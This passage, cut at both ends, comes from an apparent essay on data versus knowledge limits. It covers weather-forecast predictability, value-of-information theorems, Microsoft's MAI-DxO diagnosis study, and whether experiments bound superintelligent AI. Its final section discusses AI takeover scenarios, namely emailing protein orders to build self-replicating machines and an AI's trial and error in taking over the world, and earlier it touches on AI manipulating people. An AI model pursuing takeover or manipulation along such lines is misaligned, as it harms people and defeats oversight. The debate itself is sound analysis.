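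They add that all their data come from the satellite era and that they looked only at the middle of the lower atmosphere, outside the tropics. Their result therefore doesn't include the arrival of satellites, which improved Southern Hemisphere forecasts more than anything else did. It also can't be read as a simple sum. *Some Aspects of the Improvement in Skill of Numerical Weather Prediction* describes a period when improved models amplified errors in the starting state more than older models had, so better starting states helped forecasts beyond a few days less than expected.

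ERA5 and ERA-Interim allow a similar comparison, because ERA5 uses ECMWF's methods from 2016 and ERA-Interim used those from 2006. For the same dates, forecasts from ERA5 stay as accurate as ERA-Interim's for up to a day longer. Hersbach and colleagues think the better starting states account for most of the gain at short range and the better model also helps later. When ECMWF started forecasts from ERA5 instead of ERA-Interim, the benefit lasted well beyond the first few days. Most of the improvement looks like a gain in knowledge, though ERA5 also used some extra observations and corrected versions of old ones.

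Better methods can also make neglected records useful. An infrared instrument on the Nimbus-4 satellite measured the atmosphere from April 1970 to January 1971, but ERA5 didn't use its data. Bell reports that in recent tests for the next reanalysis, adding the data significantly improved results for the Southern Hemisphere in 1970.

Forecasts sometimes get worse even though the data and knowledge behind them have not. Progress at ECMWF seemed to pause between mid-2011 and mid-2012. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts from ERA-Interim, which used a fixed system, had got worse over the same period. This suggests that the weather had become harder to predict. Such changes in the weather often make it hard to judge whether a forecasting system has improved. For temperatures five days ahead, *ERA5 aids in forecast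 performance monitoring* (Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach) found that the scores of ERA5's fixed system accounted for 88 percent of the day-to-day variation in the scores of ECMWF's main forecast.

### Chaos and the value of better measurements

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small differences in its state grow roughly exponentially. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with an error e will stay within a tolerable error E for

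t = d × log₂(E/e)

days. Suppose errors double every two days and forecasters can tolerate an error 100 times the initial one. Their forecasts will be useful for 13.3 days. A starting state ten times more accurate adds 2 × log₂ 10, or 6.6 days, and making it ten times more accurate again adds only another 6.6. To double the original 13.3 days, they would need a starting state 100 times more accurate.

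Better knowledge can reduce e by making fuller use of the observations, and it can remove errors that the model adds during the forecast. But it can't change how fast the real atmosphere magnifies a small difference.

The formula gives too favourable a result if small errors grow faster than large ones. Bengtsson and colleagues found that errors doubled in 1.4 days early in a forecast, and in 2.8 days by the fifth day. They also cite figures showing that errors doubled faster as forecasts improved. In 1982 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that one-day ECMWF forecasts of the height of a pressure surface had a typical error of 25 metres, which took 3.5 days to double. By around 2000, the one-day error had fallen to about 11 metres, but it doubled in 1.3 days.

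If smaller errors always grow faster, there may be a limit to how far ahead we can forecast, however good the measurements. For example, if the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds five days to a forecast and each later one adds half as much as the one before, any number of improvements will add less than ten days in total. Lorenz proposed a limit of this kind in 1969. Errors in the smallest eddies grow within minutes or hours, then spread to larger and larger weather systems. People often use "butterfly effect" for any sensitivity to small differences, but some researchers reserve the term for sensitivity that imposes such a limit.

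Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. One 2019 study estimated that reducing the current errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

### Forecasts that last a month

Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast from an ERA5 starting state and compared its forecast with what happened. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how changing each number in the starting state would change the error. They adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce the error, reran the forecast and repeated this many times.

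They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. On day ten, the average squared error was 86 percent lower than for ordinary GraphCast forecasts, so the typical error was about 63 percent smaller. Every forecast improved by at least 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather. These forecasts had an anomaly correlation above 0.6 until day 27.5 and some detectable skill until day 33.

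The researchers used the later weather to choose the starting states, so these are not forecasts in the usual sense. With enough settings to try, some can fit a known outcome by chance, just as some of Google's 50 million candidate searches could match the flu record.

Vonich and Hakim have good answers to this worry. A starting state contains only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, though the real margin is smaller because neighbouring values on a weather map are usually similar. The adjustments were also about the size of ordinary errors in starting states. On average, they strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 does make part of this circulation too weak. But applying this average adjustment alone reduced the error by only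 1 or 2 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date.

A better test is to give the adjusted starting states to a different model. If these states are closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they should improve that model's forecasts too. They reduced Pangu-Weather's squared error by at most 21 percent, on day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast on the same day. Some of the difference may be technical, because Pangu-Weather uses only part of the information in GraphCast's starting state. An earlier study by the same researchers found similar gains in both models, but it covered only one heatwave.

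### Was the starting state wrong, or the model?

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up the researchers published in November 2026, makes the results much harder to interpret. This time they kept the ERA5 starting states and adjusted GraphCast itself, again with hindsight. Using about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of one percent of the model's total, they reduced the error on day ten by 86 percent, about as much as adjusting the starting states did. With only 1,536, they reduced it by 71 percent. The improvement therefore can't show whether the starting states or the model was wrong, because correcting either one can make up for errors in the other.

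They then adjusted both together, with Pangu-Weather as a check. The program accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it helped only GraphCast, the program changed the model instead. The table shows how much the errors fell, averaged over ten days, for the height of a pressure surface:

| What they changed | Without the check | With the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
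| Starting state, tested in GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Starting state, tested in Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |
| Starting state and model, tested in GraphCast | Not applicable | 75% |

The check probably removed some of the corrections for GraphCast's own faults from the starting state. It can't remove corrections for faults that both models share, and they may share several because both learned from ERA5. The researchers also fitted a separate correction to the model for each day of the forecast, which reduced the error further. They acknowledge that they can't separate real improvement from overfitting, and that this makes their earlier conclusion about 30-day predictability less certain.

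Using GraphCast to study the limit is also a problem because machine-learned models don't show the stronger butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is because the models' training data leave out small, fast processes. The models can learn how these processes affect large weather systems on average without learning how the processes magnify errors.

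The researchers tested this in a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different parts of the data. The networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks that saw everything. But only networks with nearly complete data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while errors grew much faster in the one-hour version and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. (The one-hour version also has to take 24 times as many steps, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up.)

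Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather systems in the real atmosphere too, which would explain how GraphCast can follow real weather for a month. Alternatively, GraphCast may be able to do this only because someone who knew the outcome chose its starting point. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find such starting states from observations available at the time, and nobody knows how to do that yet. So far, the experiment has made the two-week limit less certain but hasn't extended any real forecast.

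### Predicting and steering

Weather is the standard example in a more general argument about the limits of intelligence. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits some abilities however well a system reasons. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly precise measurements, and in a chaotic system even an atomic-scale uncertainty eventually becomes a large one. The time over which predictions hold grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurements, as in the formula above.

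They accept that a reasoner can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, as the model trained on the Lorenz equations roughly did. They also suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. This is more speculative, because they leave open whether chaos in single neurons affects what a person does.

The argument is right about the limit on how far ahead a reasoner can predict, but it doesn't show that people are close to that limit. In the 1950s, northern forecasters' predictions fell at least two days short of the range their own observations allowed. One reader replied that a system can be far more capable than people without being omniscient.

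Other replies pointed out that an agent can sometimes control a system without predicting it. You can't predict which way a broom balanced on your palm will be leaning in a minute, but you can keep it upright by watching it and moving your hand. Similarly, a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. If errors double every two days, they grow by only 41 percent between corrections for an agent that measures and corrects the system once a day. Chaos can even make control easier, because small pushes have large effects.

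To steer a system, an agent needs to know what its pushes will do. It also needs constant new observations, because it loses control soon after it stops looking. Other agents may also work against it. A tiny push might in principle divert a storm, but nobody can measure and model the atmosphere well enough to choose the right one. Instead, people mostly prepare in ways that don't depend on the forecast, such as building a roof.

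### How to find out which input is missing

The weather experiments suggest a test that works in other fields. It compares the gain from improving only the data with the gain from improving only the method.

| Better data, same method | Better method, same data | Likely diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps a lot | Helps little | The task is data-limited |
| Helps little | Helps a lot | The task is knowledge-limited |
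| Helps a lot | Helps a lot | Both are short, so start with the cheaper one |
| Helps little | Helps little | Try both together; if that fails, the task may be near its limit |

Trying more data and a better method together is useful in any case, because the value of the data can depend on the method. Suppose an electricity company uses daily meter readings to predict the next day's demand, with an average error of 5 percent. Hourly readings reduce the error to 4.8 percent, a better method with the daily readings reduces it to 3.5 percent, and the two together reduce it to 2 percent. The hourly readings therefore reduce the error by 1.5 points with the better method, but by only 0.2 points with the old one. If the company tested them only with the old method, it might wrongly decide that they weren't worth buying.

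When nobody has better data, researchers can remove some of what they have and see how much worse the results get, as Bengtsson and colleagues did. They should remove sources in combination as well as singly, because one source may make up for the loss of another. To test the method when nobody has a better one, they can compare it with an older one and see how much past improvements helped, though this gives only a hint about how much future improvements would help.

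Both versions of the method should be tested on the same cases, so that an easy year isn't mistaken for progress. The scores should come from measurements produced without using either version. Nobody should tune either version on the outcomes used to score it, since Vonich and Hakim were able to make a forecast look right by changing either the starting state or the model.

Whether a forecast lacks data or knowledge can change quickly. Weather forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were severely limited by a lack of data until the satellites of the 1970s. For the winter of 1990–91, Bengtsson and colleagues estimated that forecasts in both hemispheres could still be extended by one or two days, and they expected much of that gain to come from better models.

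## How much does an observation add to what an agent can do?

A better weather forecast is useful only to people who might act on it. A farmer who has to harvest on Friday, rain or shine, gains nothing from a more accurate forecast, however many bits of information it contains. The value of an observation therefore depends on the agent, meaning whoever or whatever chooses actions to bring about an outcome.

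### When information is free

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian agent. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Good's result is:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

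Here e is a possible result of the observation, and E[U(a)] is the expected utility of action a. On the left, the agent sees the result and then picks the best action. On the right, it picks one action without seeing the result. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result can still take the action it would have picked without it. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the result.

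Suppose a doctor must decide whether to operate on a patient who may have a disease. The operation always causes 10 days of illness, and it cures the disease, which would otherwise cause 50 days. The doctor should therefore operate if the chance of disease is above 20 percent. A test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
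| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of disease before the test | 30% | 80% |
| Best choice without the test | Operate (10 days lost) | Operate (10 days lost) |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 79% | 97% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 5% | 31% |
| Best choice after a negative result | Don't operate | Operate |
| Average loss with the test | 4.9 days | 10 days |
| Value of the test | 5.1 days | Nothing |
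| Information from the test | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |

The test doesn't help with the decision about patient B because the doctor would operate even after a negative result. It still gives 0.36 bits of information about the disease, so a researcher whose goal is to learn might want to run it. With these numbers, the test can change the decision only for patients whose chance of disease is between about 3 and 69 percent.

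If the doctor added a second test whose errors were independent of the first's, two negative results would lower patient B's chance of disease to about 5 percent, and the doctor could cancel the operation. The two tests together are worth 1.3 days, although either alone is worth nothing. Judging each observation separately can therefore undervalue a series of them.

Good's theorem assumes that the information costs nothing and that getting it does no harm. If the test were a biopsy that caused patient A six days of illness, the doctor should skip it. The theorem also assumes that making the observation doesn't change anything else. A person who has to show the result of a genetic test to an insurer may be better off without the test, because the insurer can react to a bad result.

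The agent must also respond correctly to what it learns. Doctors in South Korea began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid gland to healthy people. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that the country's rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose 15-fold between 1993 and 2011, while the death rate from the disease stayed the same. Nearly all the patients had surgery. An ideal Bayesian agent would have taken into account that most small thyroid tumours never cause harm, so the scans could not have made its decisions worse on average.

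### Buying data for a diagnosis

Doctors usually have to choose among many possible questions and tests, and each answer affects what they should ask next. Microsoft researchers studied these choices in a paper that *Science* published in October 2026. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) quotes Dominic King of Microsoft, who said "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" to explain why multiple-choice exams miss the skill of choosing what to ask.

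*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The participant, a physician or an AI system, can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the participant asks for. If the file doesn't contain a result, the model invents a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the participant was on the wrong track. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from an American health system's list. A diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to roughly the same treatment as the true one.

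In Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with a probability for each. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do, and the fifth checks the others' work for errors.

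The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians without reference materials diagnosed 22 percent of them correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The other scores and costs below come from *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Zimubang. MAI-DxO ran on GPT-5.

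| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians with reference materials | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a limited budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

On 325 more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right about 80 percent of the time and physicians 47 percent.

The budget version spent less than half as much as the physicians and diagnosed more than twice as many cases correctly. On the hard cases, the physicians seem to have been limited mainly by their knowledge, since more tests alone would probably not have closed the gap. However, they were generalists working alone, and in practice they could have referred such patients to specialists. GPT-5 had the same stored knowledge with and without the five roles, so adding them improved its results by helping it use that knowledge better.

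Removing the budget limit added about $3,200 per case and raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, or about $139,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the right treatment would help those patients.

Sometimes the most useful observation is also the cheapest. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. An OpenAI model working alone suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer, ordered a test to confirm the answer, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

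The difficult cases included no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system would find disease in people who need no treatment. EconoTimes notes that simulated cases also don't show whether patients would end up healthier. Microsoft plans to test the system at a hospital in Boston.

### A bettor with a tip

An observation can spare a patient days of illness or save a hospital money, but neither benefit is a fixed amount per bit. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a case where the value of information exactly equals the number of bits.

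Suppose a bettor can bet on a fair coin at even odds, where a win pays as much as the stake. Without further information, the bettor can do no better in the long run than keep their money. Now suppose a tipster predicts the flip correctly 90 percent of the time. Staking everything on each tip gives the highest average winnings, but the first wrong tip would leave the bettor with nothing, and there is a 65 percent chance of at least one wrong tip in ten bets.

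Kelly showed that a bettor who wants the fastest long-run growth should stake 80 percent of their money each time. A right tip then multiplies the money by 1.8 and a wrong one by 0.2. The growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, is

0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53

This is also the mutual information between the tip and the coin. The two are equal because Bayes' rule changes the weights of heads and tails by the same two factors after each tip. Nine right tips and one wrong one would turn $1 into about $40.

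The equality depends on the odds. If the tips are right only 51 percent of the time and a winning bet pays 95 cents on the dollar, the bettor should ignore them. They still contain a little information, but like patient B's test, they would never change the best action. In 1988 Barron and Cover proved that in any investment market, information can raise the best possible growth rate by at most its mutual information with the returns.

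### Feedback and entropy

Many agents try to keep something in a particular state, such as a room at 20 °C. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much observation can help with this. They measured uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state and the sum covers all of them. A system equally likely to be in any of eight states has an entropy of 3 bits, and one in a known state has zero entropy.

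A controller is anything that acts on the system. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop controller uses feedback, like a heater with a thermostat. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction a controller achieves with feedback. ΔH_open is the largest reduction any controller could achieve without feedback, using the same set of actions. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C, which determines the controller's action.

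For example, a switch may be up or down with equal probability, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, neither action reduces the one bit of uncertainty about its position. A controller that can see the switch flips it only when it is down. This always leaves the switch up, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of entropy. If the controller misreads the switch one time in ten, it removes 0.53 bits, which again equals the mutual information between its reading and the switch's initial position.

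If the controller could push the switch up from either position, it could remove the whole bit without observing the switch. Observation would then add nothing, just as nobody needs to see where a marble starts in a bowl to know it will settle at the bottom.

In a later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd offer one way to see why the limit holds. Once a controller with feedback has chosen an action, it is like a controller without feedback that always takes that action, except that it faces a narrower range of starting states. The narrowing reduces entropy by I(X; C) bits on average, and the action itself can remove at most ΔH_open more.

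This also sets a minimum on the information needed to control a chaotic system. If the uncertainty grows by half a bit a day under every available action, the controller needs at least half a bit of new information a day to stop the uncertainty from growing.

A system can have very low entropy and still fail; a broken heating system that always leaves the house at freezing point is an example. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions.

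### Can one bit buy more than one bit of steering?

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, asked a similar question about an agent with many possible goals. Suppose the agent receives a random goal and acts on it, and a stranger sees only the outcome. Steering, measured in bits, is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, or how much the stranger can learn about the goal. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of steering. Wentworth conjectured that observing N more bits can add at most N bits of steering.

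Suppose a staircase light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. The upstairs switch is up or down at random, and an agent downstairs can see neither that switch nor the light. Whatever the agent does, the light is equally likely to be on or off, so the agent has no control over it. If the agent can see the upstairs switch, it can turn the light on or off as it likes, so one bit of observation has added one bit of control.

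But the conjecture is false, as a second example shows. A channel can carry a message of a million bits, but only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the channel outputs only zeros. This table shows how the amount of steering depends on how many bits of the password the sender has seen:

| Password bits seen | Chance of guessing the rest | Bits of steering |
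| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 10^15 | About a billionth |
| 30 | 1 in a million | About 1 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| 50 | Certain | 1,000,000 |

Each bit of the password the agent learns doubles the agent's steering, so the last bit alone adds half a million bits of steering. There is no upper limit on how much a single bit can add, because the same password could guard a channel of any size.

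This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's result, because they measure how much a controller reduces uncertainty about the system's state, while Wentworth measures how closely the outcome depends on the agent's goal. A sender without the password already knows almost exactly what the channel will output, namely zeros. The password therefore removes hardly any uncertainty about the output, but it lets the sender choose the output. If the sender's goals are random, the password even makes the outputs less predictable overall. In the staircase example, both measures give one bit.

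### Why it takes a lock

The usual reply is that the password has this power only because somebody already built a channel that carries a million bits and made using it depend on 50 bits. Similarly, a bank password lets someone move a fortune only because the bank and the money already exist.

In one version of this reply, the world is a row of bits that changes by fixed, reversible rules. To use a lock in this world, an agent must know the password and also which bits the lock checks and which bits it moves. When this information is written out separately for each bit, it is always longer than the amount of steering it makes possible.

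A regular rule can be much shorter. If the lock swaps one block of bits with another, an agent needs to know only the blocks' positions and lengths. Describing a block of a million bits then takes only about ten bits more than describing a block of a thousand. The writer who proposed this model therefore doubts there is any strict theorem that total knowledge must exceed steering. The laws of nature are also regular, so people can learn a short law once and use it in many places.

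A single observation can make a large difference even in a system that nobody designed, such as the human body. One patient in the Microsoft study had been falling for months and had weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth that fell out. Zimubang reports that GPT-5 alone investigated nerve problems and ended with a vague explanation. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy, for which the standard treatment is vitamin C. One test result can matter this much because the patient's body can do most of the repair itself once it has the missing vitamin.

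### Knowing what an observation bears on

Good's theorem, Kelly's formula and the password example all assume that the agent already knows how the observation relates to what it cares about. A ship's surgeon in 1700 could not have used a vitamin C reading because he lacked that knowledge. Scurvy was common at sea and lemons would have cured it, but the surgeon could not have worked out from a number for an unknown substance that he should give the crew lemons.

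Kelly's bets give a way to measure what this knowledge is worth. Suppose a tipster is right either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, and the bettor considers the two equally likely. The first tip is useless, because the coin is as likely to land against it as with it. But the bettor can follow every tip with half the money and bet against every tip with the other half. One of the halves will grow as fast as if the bettor had known which kind of tipster this was. Not knowing therefore costs the bettor at most one doubling, however many bets they make.

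The same method works for a tipster who speaks in code. If there are a million possible codes, the bettor can divide the money into a million equal parts and bet each part according to a different code. The bettor will then be at most 20 doublings behind somebody who knows the code, however many bets they make. At 0.53 doublings per bet, the tips should make up for that in about 38 bets, and the bettor should keep gaining after that.

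The bettor can learn the code this way only because every coin lands and settles the bet. A doctor who never hears what happened to the patients has no similar way to learn what their symptoms meant.

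## Does the need for new data set the pace of science and AI?

If a treatment adds ten years to people's lives, doctors can't see the whole effect in less than ten years, however fast they think. Some writers believe that waits like this will set the pace of science even after AI systems become far more intelligent than people.

### Thinkism

In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised a scenario popular among people who expected AI to transform the world almost overnight. In this scenario, an AI works out in a few hours how proteins fold and orders some proteins by email. They arrive two days later and, when mixed, assemble into a tiny machine that can build more advanced machines. Kelly called the belief behind this, that intelligence alone can solve problems, "thinkism". Curing cancer or ageing, he wrote, will take many experiments on living things,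 and these take days, months or years because cells work at their own speed. A simulated cell could run faster, but somebody would still have to check it against real cells. Kelly thought that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

The last claim goes too far, because old records can hold undiscovered knowledge, as the records of Mercury's orbit did. The protein part of the scenario also looks less foolish now that AlphaFold has learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins from existing data. Kelly's objection works better against the rest of the scenario, because we can't tell from the shapes of natural proteins whether a new mixture of them will assemble itself into a working machine.

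The 2023 essay *Limits to Learning* reaches a similar conclusion from human history. It argues that people can do more than chimpanzees mainly because they copy what earlier people found by trial and error. Even a very clever child who grew up without human contact would never invent counting. European explorers starved in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived, because they hadn't learned to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make the right clothes. The essay infers that an AI attempting something unprecedented, such as taking over the world, would also have to try and fail first, and that people would notice the failures.

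The Arctic example is a good one, but two of the essay's other examples support the opposite conclusion. The Romans never invented a number system with a zero, and Einstein never thought of putting wheels on a suitcase. People had the observations they needed for both inventions but lacked the idea, which a better reasoner might supply. Another of the essay's examples is a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having immediate access to the next fifty years of research papers. Many people would choose the papers, but those would contain fifty years of thinking as well as measurements.

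Timothy B. Lee makes a version of this argument in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023). A chess program can see the whole board and knows all the rules, so more computation makes it play better. But generals, inventors and companies rarely have all the facts they need, and they get many of them only by trying something. Thomas Edison, for example, tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Lee adds that a physics student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks won't get beyond it by reading 180 more. For the same reason, he expected AI systems to level off near human performance on many tasks.

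That hasn't happened in mathematics, where AI systems have proved theorems that people had been unable to prove. But a computer can check results in mathematics, as in chess, without observing anything, so these proofs don't count against Lee's main argument.

Lee raised the problem of trial and error with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* he was criticising. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer can choose designs that work without precise measurements. Lego bricks, for instance, click into place without anyone having to measure where they are.

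### How thinking can shorten the wait

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend this reply in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that very fast thinkers would spend much of their time waiting for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, not 18, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

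But they argue that thinking can also reduce the number of experiments and the time each one takes. A reasoner may find the answer in old observations, or think of a faster test. It can run many unreliable tests at once, or combine several questions in one complicated experiment and then work out each answer from the results.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes ten days because the bacteria need that long to grow.

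| Plan | Tests | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test one compound after another | Up to 999 | Up to 27 years |
| Mix half of the remaining compounds together, test the mixture, and repeat | 10 | 100 days |
| Test every compound separately, all at once | 1,000 | 10 days |
| Test ten coded mixtures, all at once | 10 | 10 days |

For the last plan, the researcher numbers the compounds from 1 to 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacteria, the matching digit of the right compound's number is 1, and if it doesn't, that digit is 0.

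Good reasoning has cut the search from 27 years to ten days, with only ten tests. It can't shorten the wait further without a faster test, and ten yes-or-no results are about the fewest that can pick out one compound in 1,000. The researcher also has to know already that only one compound works, that the compounds don't interfere with each other, and that the right one still works when diluted with about 500 others. If two compounds worked, the results could point to a third one that doesn't.

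Yudkowsky and Soares's best real example is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. The researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment.

They also contrast software with space probes. Programmers can test a change in seconds, so they work by trial and error. A failed launch is so expensive that engineers spend years getting a probe right beforehand. This shows that people do replace experiments with thought when experiments are expensive. But *Limits to Learning* argues that the Moon landings succeeded partly because the engineers had the budget to fail at building rockets first. Careful design works best in a field that has already been through expensive failures.

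Their last example is general relativity, which they say went eight years without a test on new data. They write that the delay did not hold up real progress because Mercury's orbit already supported the theory. Einstein completed the theory in 1915 and astronomers tested it in 1919, so the wait was under four years. They seem to count from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight and got half the correct figure. His later correction supports their case, because he made it by completing the theory, before anyone had managed to measure the bending.

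Yudkowsky and Soares picked these examples, and all of them are successes. They show that thinking can replace some experiments, but not how much of the waiting in a typical project a much better reasoner could remove.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the concept of marginal return from economics, which is how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

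He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent agent. The outside world, including cells, animals and machines, takes a certain time to respond. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many theories and few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People impose limits through laws, habits and unwillingness to take part. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

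Most of these limits loosen in the long run. An AI that lacks particle data today could help build a bigger collider. It might also find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that they depend on skill more than on long searches. He also thinks many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to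 wait for the results of earlier ones.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent much of the 25 years gathering data. They noticed the unusual DNA sequences in the 1980s, but no experiment confirmed what bacteria use them for until 2007. Amodei calls his figures guesses, and he has a commercial interest in high ones.

### What infinitely fast thinking is worth

Suppose a research project takes two years, one of thinking and one of waiting for experiments. If the thinking took no time at all, the project would still take a year, so infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the project and thinking becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes

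1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With w at one half, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast brings that only to 1.98.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to research budgets. In his model, a project consists of many tasks that people or machines can do, and the slowest tasks hold back the rest. He also assumes that a laboratory can move money between tasks. In his main example, infinitely productive machines would make research

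1 / (r × (1 − s))²

times as fast. Here s is the share of spending that goes on machines now, and r is the share of people's current tasks that people would still do.

Jones puts s at about a third, because salaries account for roughly two thirds of research spending in the United States. If machines become infinitely good at what they already do but take over nothing new, r is 1 and research goes 2.25 times as fast. Finishing a third of the work instantly makes a project 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on the remaining work speeds it up by another factor of 1.5. The second factor may be too high for biology, since doubling a laboratory's budget doesn't make cells divide twice as fast.

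It may also overstate the gain from AI in particular, because the machines include microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, the gain would fall to 1.44.

Automating more of researchers' tasks makes a much bigger difference. If infinitely capable machines did a quarter of what researchers do now, progress would be four times as fast. It would be ten times as fast if they did about half, and 225 times as fast if they did 90 percent. Jones therefore expects AI to speed up pure mathematics and software far more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up more of the work.

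The results depend on how strongly slow tasks hold back fast ones. The value Jones uses matches the median estimate from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study covered how people's contributions combine, not how machines affect research. His other evidence is more persuasive. An economist's computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at nearly that rate.

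The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply a similar model to the whole economy. In Kording and Marinescu (2025), *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, output Y depends on physical production P and intelligence I:

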